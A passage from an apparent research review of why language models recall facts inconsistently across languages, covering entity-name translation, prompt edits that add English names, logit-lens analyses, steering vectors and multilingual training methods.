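|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 9.2 points | 27B | 4.0 points |
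| Qwen 3 | 8B | 9.6 points | 32B | 7.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 16.3 points | 70B | 10.1 points |
| Aya Expanse | 8B | 16.5 points | 32B | 13.0 points |
| Apertus | 8B | 9.2 points | 70B | 9.2 points |

These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The researchers' analysis combines all the families, and differences in training between them can obscure the effect of size. The table also compares average accuracy, so two models with the same gap could differ in how often they answer the same questions correctly.

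#### Inconsistency from one run to the next

Some apparent differences between languages come from random variation between runs. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly each time it is asked a question, in either language. If a tester asks once in each language, the model will be right in exactly one of them 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that this kind of variation explains most of the gap in leading models. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 each question ten times per language. Combining the answers narrowed the gap between languages. They estimate that about 90% of questions in one dataset and 95% in another showed no systematic difference between languages, only more variable answers in some languages.

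If that is right, many of these models' failures reflect low confidence rather than missing knowledge. A weakly connected name could be one cause of that low confidence, so the finding doesn't rule out a role for shared representations. But one answer per language would then be a poor measure of whether a model has learned a fact in both.

Removing randomness from the model's output isn't a reliable solution. When Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when an organisation founded in 1992 was established, its answers averaged 1991.7 under the default settings. With randomness turned off, it answered 1986 every time.

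### A stronger test of individual facts

A better test would start with facts that the model recalls in one language and measure whether translation accuracy predicts which of them it also recalls in another. This excludes facts the model recalls in neither language and removes most of the effect of overall accuracy.

The direction of translation matters. If the model learned the fact in English and the question is in Japanese, the relevant tests are whether it can translate the subject into English (フランス to "France") and the object into Japanese ("Paris" to パリ). Liu and colleagues' "aligned" label counts translations in the opposite directions equally.

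With English as language *a* and Japanese as language *b*, a logistic regression can include all four translations:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{baseline} + \beta_1 S_{b \to a} + \beta_2 O_{a \to b} + \beta_3 S_{a \to b} + \beta_4 O_{b \to a}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model recalls the fact in language *b*, given that it recalls it in *a*. *S* is the proportion of attempts in which the model translates the subject correctly, and *O* is the same proportion for the object. The baseline includes the other likely predictors, which are the frequency of the names and the fact, token counts, spelling similarity, the relation and the language pair.

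The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose facts with a wide range of names, including rare ones and ones that differ across languages, and list the acceptable aliases.
2. Ask each factual question and each translation about ten times, varying the examples in the prompt.
3. Keep the facts that the model usually recalls in language *a*. Use two wordings of the question to reduce lucky guesses.
4. Fit the regression with the baseline alone, then add the four translation scores.
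5. Compare the two versions on entities that weren't used to fit them. Keep all the facts about an entity together, so that the same name never appears in both groups.

The coefficient β₁ would provide the clearest evidence. Translating フランス produces "France", which isn't part of the Japanese answer, so a shared answer key can't create the relationship. β₂ is harder to interpret because both tasks require the model to write パリ. β₃ and β₄ serve as comparisons. If a model is just more familiar with some entities, all four directions should predict recall about equally well. If it uses the mappings in the three-stage account, β₁ and β₂ should be larger than β₃ and β₄.

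#### What added predictive value would look like

Suppose the baseline predicts recall in Japanese with an AUROC of 0.80 on new entities. If adding translation scores raises the AUROC to 0.86, the scores contain information that the other predictors don't. If the AUROC stays at 0.80, the scores add nothing, however strongly they correlate with recall on their own.

A simpler comparison uses facts for which the baseline predicts a 50% chance of recall. If the model recalls 65% of the facts whose subjects it can translate and 35% of the others, translation clearly helps identify which facts carry over. If the figures are 51% and 49%, translation has almost no practical value for this purpose. The tester should again report results with and without the frequency counts.

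To test whether the relationship holds across model families, the researcher could fit the regression on Llama, Qwen and Gemma and use it to predict OLMo's answers, then repeat this with each of the other families left out. Running the test separately at each model size would show whether translation becomes a better or worse predictor as models grow.

Testing large models requires harder names than those in KLAR. When a model translates nearly every name correctly, as Gemma 12B almost does by the loose definition, there are too few failures to compare with its successes. The test requires only the model's answers, so researchers could also run it on commercial models, using page views or another substitute for name frequency. They would have to limit or record any reasoning before the answer, because a model that first translates the whole question into English is no longer recalling the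 fact directly from the Japanese name.

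## Does supplying or improving the link between names make facts more consistent?

A model may translate フランス (France) correctly and recall facts about France in Japanese only because France is famous. Experiments can control for fame by asking the same model for the same fact with and without help linking the Japanese and English names. The amount of Japanese training text and the difficulty of the fact also stay constant. If the help makes answers more consistent across languages, the model was having trouble with the name or not making full use of it. But the help may change more than the link, since an English word in a Japanese question also introduces a different script, different tokens and a hint of another language.

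### Putting the English name in the question

Liu and colleagues followed up their correlations by changing KLAR's questions in two ways. SubSub replaces the subject with its English name, so the Japanese question about France's capital begins "Franceの首都は" instead of "フランスの首都は". SubInj keeps the Japanese name and adds the English one in brackets, as in "フランス (France) の首都は". The rest of the question stays in Japanese, and the model still has to answer パリ (Paris). The English names come from the dataset, so the model receives the right name even when it couldn't have translated the Japanese one.

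The table shows the average Jaccard index under each condition. The last column, calculated from the rounded scores, gives SubInj's gain as a share of the distance between the original score and a perfect score of 1.

| Model | Original | SubSub | SubInj | Relative gain, SubInj | Share of the gap closed, SubInj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 17.3% | 18% |
| Gemma 4B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 10.6% | 23% |
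| Gemma 12B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 6.2% | 23% |
| Llama 1B | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 17.8% | 20% |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 14.3% | 28% |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 10.0% | 31% |
| Qwen 1.7B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 14.5% | 14% |
| Qwen 4B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 12.4% | 20% |
| Qwen 8B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 9.2% | 18% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 4.8% | 1% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 31.6% | 17% |
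| OLMo 13B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 43.9% | 26% |

SubInj made every model more consistent and always did better than SubSub, which made OLMo 1B less consistent. Recall improved too, from 0.43 to 0.56 in OLMo 13B and from 0.73 to 0.76 in Gemma 12B. It improved most in non-Latin scripts, where the original name shares few or no tokens with the English one.

#### Do larger models need less help?

Relative gains shrink as models get larger in the three multilingual families but grow in OLMo, whose training text is mainly English. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger multilingual models already link names well, while OLMo links them poorly and needs enough capacity to use the English name.

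The contrast is weaker than the relative gains suggest. Llama's absolute gain hardly changes with size (0.09, 0.09 and 0.08), so its relative gain falls mainly because the starting score rises. In all four families, the gain closes a larger share of the remaining gap for the largest model than for the smallest. Larger multilingual models have less inconsistency to remove, but supplying the English name removes at least as large a share of it.

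Some of the gain in consistency follows automatically from better recall, because the Jaccard index rises with accuracy. A rough correction uses average recall and the average Jaccard index to estimate the share of facts recalled in both languages. With this correction, agreement beyond chance still rises from about 0.23 to 0.34 in OLMo 13B and from about 0.54 to 0.61 in Gemma 12B. The English name therefore seems to make the models recall more of the same facts in different languages, not just more facts overall.

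#### Spanish and Japanese names

To find out whether English was special, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on four models with Spanish or Japanese names. These are the consistency scores when the extra name appeared beside the original one:

| Model | Original | English name added | Spanish name added | Japanese name added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
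| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Spanish names worked nearly as well as English ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shared script and vocabulary, and to a common space that favours languages with a lot of training text. Many Spanish names are also identical to the English ones, so this comparison can't show how well a distinctly Spanish name would work. Japanese names helped less but improved results for three of the four models. A second name may simply give the model another chance to identify the entity.

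Replacing the subject with its Japanese name lowered OLMo 13B's recall from 0.43 to 0.27 but slightly raised its consistency, from 0.39 to 0.41. Using the same name across languages makes the questions more alike, which can raise consistency without improving the model's knowledge or its links between names. The consistency gains from English names are more convincing because recall also rose.

#### What changed inside the models

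Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank among all tokens through the layers, both in the language of the question and in six languages, including English, Chinese and Korean. When the question contained the English subject, the answer ranked higher in all of these languages, especially in the later layers. They conclude that a better-aligned subject leads to a better-aligned object.

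This result is about the answer, not the subject. Words for Paris in several languages are likely to rank higher whenever a model gets closer to answering "Paris", whatever the reason. The logit lens therefore confirms that the English name makes the answer easier to retrieve, but not that フランス and "France" have come to share a representation.

### A missing link or stronger English associations?

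English names may help simply because the training data contains more text about entities under those names. In mainly English data, "France" appears with "Paris" far more often than フランス does with パリ. An English name could trigger the stronger association even if the model could already identify the entity from its Japanese name.

The size of the gains suggests that untranslatable names don't fully explain them. By the estimate used above, SubInj raised the share of consistent cases in Gemma 12B from 64% to about 69%, or roughly 18,000 more cases. All four translations had failed in only about 1,000 of this model's cases, so most of the improvement must have come from facts where it could translate at least one name in at least one direction. OLMo 13B gained about 55,000 cases, and all four translations had failed in 41,000, so missing links could explain much more of its improvement. These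 comparisons use the loose definition of "aligned", which doesn't show whether the model could translate the subject into English.

#### Names in the language of the fact

English isn't always the most useful language. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested large models that write out their reasoning, usually in English, before answering. The questions, such as one in English about a Serbian monastery, covered local knowledge that probably appears in only one or a few languages. The researchers began the models' reasoning with a sentence that gave the key name in the language of the original source. In the control condition, they left the name out of that sentence.

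Averaged over three models, the name raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when the question and the source used different scripts, and by 0.5 points when they used the same one. For Qwen3-235B, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.6% on different-script questions and stayed at 32.7% on same-script questions. The control mattered because the opening sentence alone raised GPT-OSS-120B's overall accuracy from 20.6% to 21.2%. The name then added another percentage point.

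The original name is often not English here, so English associations can't explain the whole effect. But the original name may call up whatever the model learned under that name, in any language, and that could explain the whole effect. It may also clarify which entity the question is about, since rare names often have no settled spelling in another script. The gains are also small, and even with the correct name, Qwen3-235B was still about four points less accurate than on questions in the same script.

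#### The missing check

If SubInj works by supplying a missing link, its gains should be largest for subjects the model can't translate into English. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison, although they ran both the translations and the modified questions on the same facts.

A fair comparison has to start with facts that the model recalls in English but not in, say, Japanese. Otherwise, translatable subjects would show smaller gains simply because the model already recalls more facts about them. For each group of subjects, the tester then measures the repair rate, the share of these facts that the model recalls once the English name appears in the question. Some failures will disappear by chance or because the question has become longer, so a control question should repeat the Japanese name in the brackets instead. With *R* as the repair rate, the test is:

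$$\text{Extra repair} = \left(R_{\text{English}} - R_{\text{repeated}}\right)_{\text{can't translate}} - \left(R_{\text{English}} - R_{\text{repeated}}\right)_{\text{can translate}}$$

Suppose the repeated name repairs 10% of failures, both for subjects the model can translate and for those it can't. If the English name repairs 25% of failures in the first group and 60% in the second, it beats the repeated name by 15 percentage points in the first and 50 in the second. The extra repair is the difference, 35 points, which would support the missing-link explanation. If the English name repairs 40% in both groups, the extra repair is zero, and the ability to translate a subject doesn't predict whether the English name will help.

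Frequency could still confound this comparison. Subjects that a model can't translate are often rare in Japanese, so its Japanese associations for them are also weak, and an English name would help more under either explanation. The two groups should therefore have similar name and fact frequencies in Japanese. Another control would be to put the English name of a different entity in the brackets, such as フランス (Spain), to see how far the model follows the English name when it conflicts with the Japanese one.

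Suppose the repair rate for translatable subjects were well above the control. The model could have produced these English names itself, so its difficulty would lie in using the link while recalling a fact, or in weak Japanese associations. The patching test for named entities could help separate these causes, because it inserts a state formed from the non-English names without adding any English text.

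### When a model can translate but doesn't

The clearest evidence that a model can have a link between names without using it comes from tests of translating the answers to facts, not their subjects. Lu and colleagues studied Llama-3.2-3B with 477 facts covering ten relations in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model translated 56.1% of the answers correctly from English but recalled only 21.3% of the facts in the other five languages. Many of the answers, such as "mammal" or a colour, aren't named entities.

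Lu and colleagues used the logit lens at layer 21 to divide the failures into two types. In 21.7% of them, the correct English answer was the model's top candidate at that layer, but the model failed to write it in the language of the question. They call this a conversion error. In the other 78.3%, the top candidate was not the correct English answer, which they count as a retrieval error. Fixing every conversion error would have raised recall to about 38%, still well below the translation score.

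This division depends heavily on the choice of layer. In the appendix's counts at neighbouring layers, the share of conversion errors is 12% at layer 20 and 51% at layer 26. The matching rule also accepts a fragment of the English answer, so some matches may be accidental. Both kinds of error clearly occur, but their proportions are uncertain.

#### A vector that improves conversion

To find out whether the model could convert more answers than it did, Lu and colleagues compared its states during translation and recall. They averaged the final token's state at layer 21 over many prompts of each kind, then added the difference to the model's state when it answered a new factual question:

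$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \left(\bar{h}_{\text{translation}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}\right)$$

The same vector served every language and relation, so it contained no information about a particular answer. On test questions where the model had already formed the correct English answer, the vector raised the rate of correct conversion from 39.56% to 67.74%. The improvement was greatest in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Neuron activity during recall also became more like its activity during translation, which supports the idea that the model had not been using an ability it already had.

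However, the vector also made the correct English answer form more often, sometimes where the logit lens had previously shown a meaningless word such as "WHAT". Some of the overall improvement in recall may therefore have come from something other than better conversion.

#### Retrieval problems that names don't reveal

Many failures came earlier, when the model had to identify which relation the question was about. At layer 16, the English word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top candidate at the final token in 43.30% of English questions but only 32.65% of non-English ones. A test that translates only the subject and object can't detect these failures.

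Lu and colleagues also disabled the five attention heads most important for each relation in English. This made the model less accurate on non-English questions it had answered correctly, but had little effect on those it had got wrong. The model therefore seems to depend on the components that recall facts in English when it succeeds in other languages, but hardly uses them when it fails.

The researchers addressed this problem with a second vector. They averaged the model's final-token states over prompts containing five solved examples, then added the average at layer 3 while the model processed a prompt without examples. Together, the two vectors raised recall by 19.04 percentage points on average and by up to 37.6 points in the weakest language. This worked better than having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back, but not as well as putting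 five solved examples in the prompt.

That last result limits how far these findings apply to KLAR. Liu and colleagues always include three solved examples, which may already prevent many of the failures that Lu and colleagues saw. Lu and colleagues also tested only one model, but their results show why a high translation score may not predict recall, which requires the model to convert names unprompted.

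#### Errors in the last layers

Wang and colleagues examined facts that Llama 2 or BLOOM recalled in English but got wrong in another language. In the middle layers, the correct answer rose in rank much as it did when the model answered correctly. A wrong answer overtook it only in the final layers. In one example, Llama 2 ranked "Ottawa" above "Toronto" until those layers, but wrote the Chinese for "Toronto".

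Conversion appears more important in Wang and colleagues' results than in Lu and colleagues', partly because the two studies selected different failures. Wang and colleagues considered only facts the model could recall in English, whereas Lu and colleagues counted all failures, including those on facts the model may never have learned.

To avoid the late errors, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a linear function that predicts the final state directly from an earlier one:

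$$h_{\text{final}} \approx W h_n + b$$

They estimated the matrix *W* and the vector *b* separately for each language, using 25 facts per relation that the model already answered correctly. For Llama 2, the function starts at layer 30 of 32, so it replaces only the end of the computation. Average accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% in Llama 2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in the smallest BLOOM model, and consistency also improved. The researchers tested on the whole dataset, including the facts used to estimate the function, but those facts were already correct and so couldn't have contributed to the gain.

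The shortcut corrected about 16% of Llama 2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's, after subtracting any new errors it caused. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of facts raised Llama 2's accuracy only to 72.26% and lowered BLOOM's to 31.73%. The shortcut recovered some of the missing answers from states the models had already formed, without changing how they read the subject's name, so a weak link between subject names can't explain those failures.

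### Training a model to link names

Prompts and added vectors work on an already trained model. Training can change the links between names, but it also changes much else, so it matters what each study compares and measures.

#### Sentences with names from another language

*X-FACTR* (2020) proposed training models on code-switched sentences, in which entity names are swapped into another language, so that the names would help connect knowledge across languages. *EntityCS* (Whitehouse, Christopoulou and Iacobacci, 2022) did this on a large scale. It replaced the linked names in 54.5 million English Wikipedia sentences with their Wikidata labels in other languages, using up to five languages per sentence.

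They then trained XLM-R, a multilingual model that fills in blanks, on the mixed sentences. When the blanks covered whole names, its accuracy on the factual questions from *X-FACTR* rose from 3.5% to 6.1%. Accuracy rose from 9.4% to 19.4% for single-token answers, but only from 2.6% to 3.0% for longer ones. When the researchers placed the blanks at random in the same sentences, overall accuracy fell to 2.5%.

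Seeing names from two languages in the same contexts was therefore not enough to improve recall. The model had to be trained to predict the names. This training may have taught it to produce them, or taught it the facts in the sentences, as well as strengthening the links. The evaluation also measured accuracy rather than consistency.

Ai and colleagues measured consistency directly, using English statements that name the subject in another language. Of the training methods they compared, code-switching and word alignment improved consistency most, especially for languages in non-Latin scripts. Word alignment trains a model to match each word with its translation in a parallel sentence. Its benefit appeared from the middle layers onwards, where other versions of XLM-R became less consistent. Instruction tuning helped much less, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was no more consistent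 than its base model.

These results fit the idea that explicit links between words make facts more consistent. However, the code-switching model was trained on English sentences with foreign names, the same format that Ai and colleagues tested. Some of its advantage may therefore come from familiarity with mixed sentences, which wouldn't help with a question written entirely in Tamil. Word alignment avoids this objection because its training sentences don't mix languages.

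Mixed-language text may help for reasons unrelated to particular names. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models with good translation scores still had trouble using knowledge across languages, and that fine-tuning on mixed-language text reduced the problem. This worked even when the text came from an unrelated domain, and it also improved performance in languages that weren't in the fine-tuning text. New links between individual names can't easily explain such a broad effect, so the models may have learned to combine information across languages more generally.

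Teaching a model to reason about names has had a smaller effect so far. Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned two models on several hundred examples of reasoning about which original name a respelled name might stand for. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 18.1% to 18.9% on one of their two sets of questions.

#### Parallel text and consistency training

Parallel text, which gives the same content in several languages, should strengthen links between names. Shao and colleagues found that it improved translation far more than code-switched text, which merely mixes languages. Restoring only the parallel documents to their training data raised the average translation score by 10.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for only the code-switched documents.

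Von Rad and colleagues tested whether parallel text also improves factual consistency. They gave OLMo-2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B further training on 235.5 million tokens of mostly translated talks in 12 languages. Separately, they compared four ways of training the original models on PolyFact's multiple-choice questions:

- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model on the correct answers in each language.
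- DCO trains it to give similar probabilities to equivalent answers in different languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed the method and found that it improved consistency across 26 languages.
- CM-Align uses the model's English behaviour as a guide for its other languages.
- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. In this version, the model answers each question in all 12 languages and receives a reward for each correct answer, plus a bonus if all 12 are correct.

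The table gives the starting scores and the change from each kind of training, in percentage points. RankC measures agreement between languages on PolyFact's multiple-choice questions. The KLAR columns show free-form recall in the seven KLAR languages included in the training.

| Training | OLMo, RankC | OLMo, KLAR recall | Qwen, RankC | Qwen, KLAR recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 57.3 | 24.6 | 62.4 | 47.7 |
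| Parallel text | +1.3 | −7.5 | −1.2 | −8.8 |
| SFT | −0.6 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +5.9 | +6.3 | +5.9 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +1.6 | +11.8 | +1.1 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | −0.1 | +8.4 | +1.6 | +9.4 |

Training on parallel text made consistency slightly better in OLMo and slightly worse in Qwen, and it clearly reduced free-form recall in both. In the ten KLAR languages not included in the training, recall fell by another 5.0 points in OLMo and 12.0 in Qwen. Von Rad and colleagues think the training disrupted how the models write answers more than it erased knowledge. OLMo's accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, which supports this explanation. Qwen's fell by 5.2 points in widely used languages, so Qwen may also have lost some knowledge. The training text also presented each talk as a series of labelled translations, which may have encouraged the models to continue in that format.

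The four other methods show that consistency and recall can improve separately. DCO gave Qwen its largest gain in RankC but slightly lowered its KLAR recall, while GRPO improved OLMo's KLAR recall by 8.4 points and left its RankC almost unchanged. The study doesn't report consistency on KLAR, so its results aren't directly comparable with those for SubSub and SubInj.

Names caused particular difficulty after GRPO. Relations whose answers are proper nouns made up 55% of KLAR but accounted for 76% of the new errors in French, 73% in Spanish and 61% in Russian, the last not far above their share of the dataset. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that Wikidata is partly responsible, because it often stores an English label instead of the local name. Training on such labels would reward the model for leaving names in English and weaken the conversion that consistent recall requires.

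None of these experiments measured entity translation before and after training, so they can't show whether better links produced the gains. The missing measurements matter most for parallel text. If training on parallel text improved name translation while recall fell, translation scores would be a poor guide to the effects of training. If name translation also fell, the results would be consistent with translation and recall depending on the same links.

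Running the translation test on every trained model would show which of these happened. The most useful comparison would be between names within one model. If stronger links cause better recall, the facts that become consistent should mostly involve names the model learned to translate during training, rather than equally common names whose translation didn't change.
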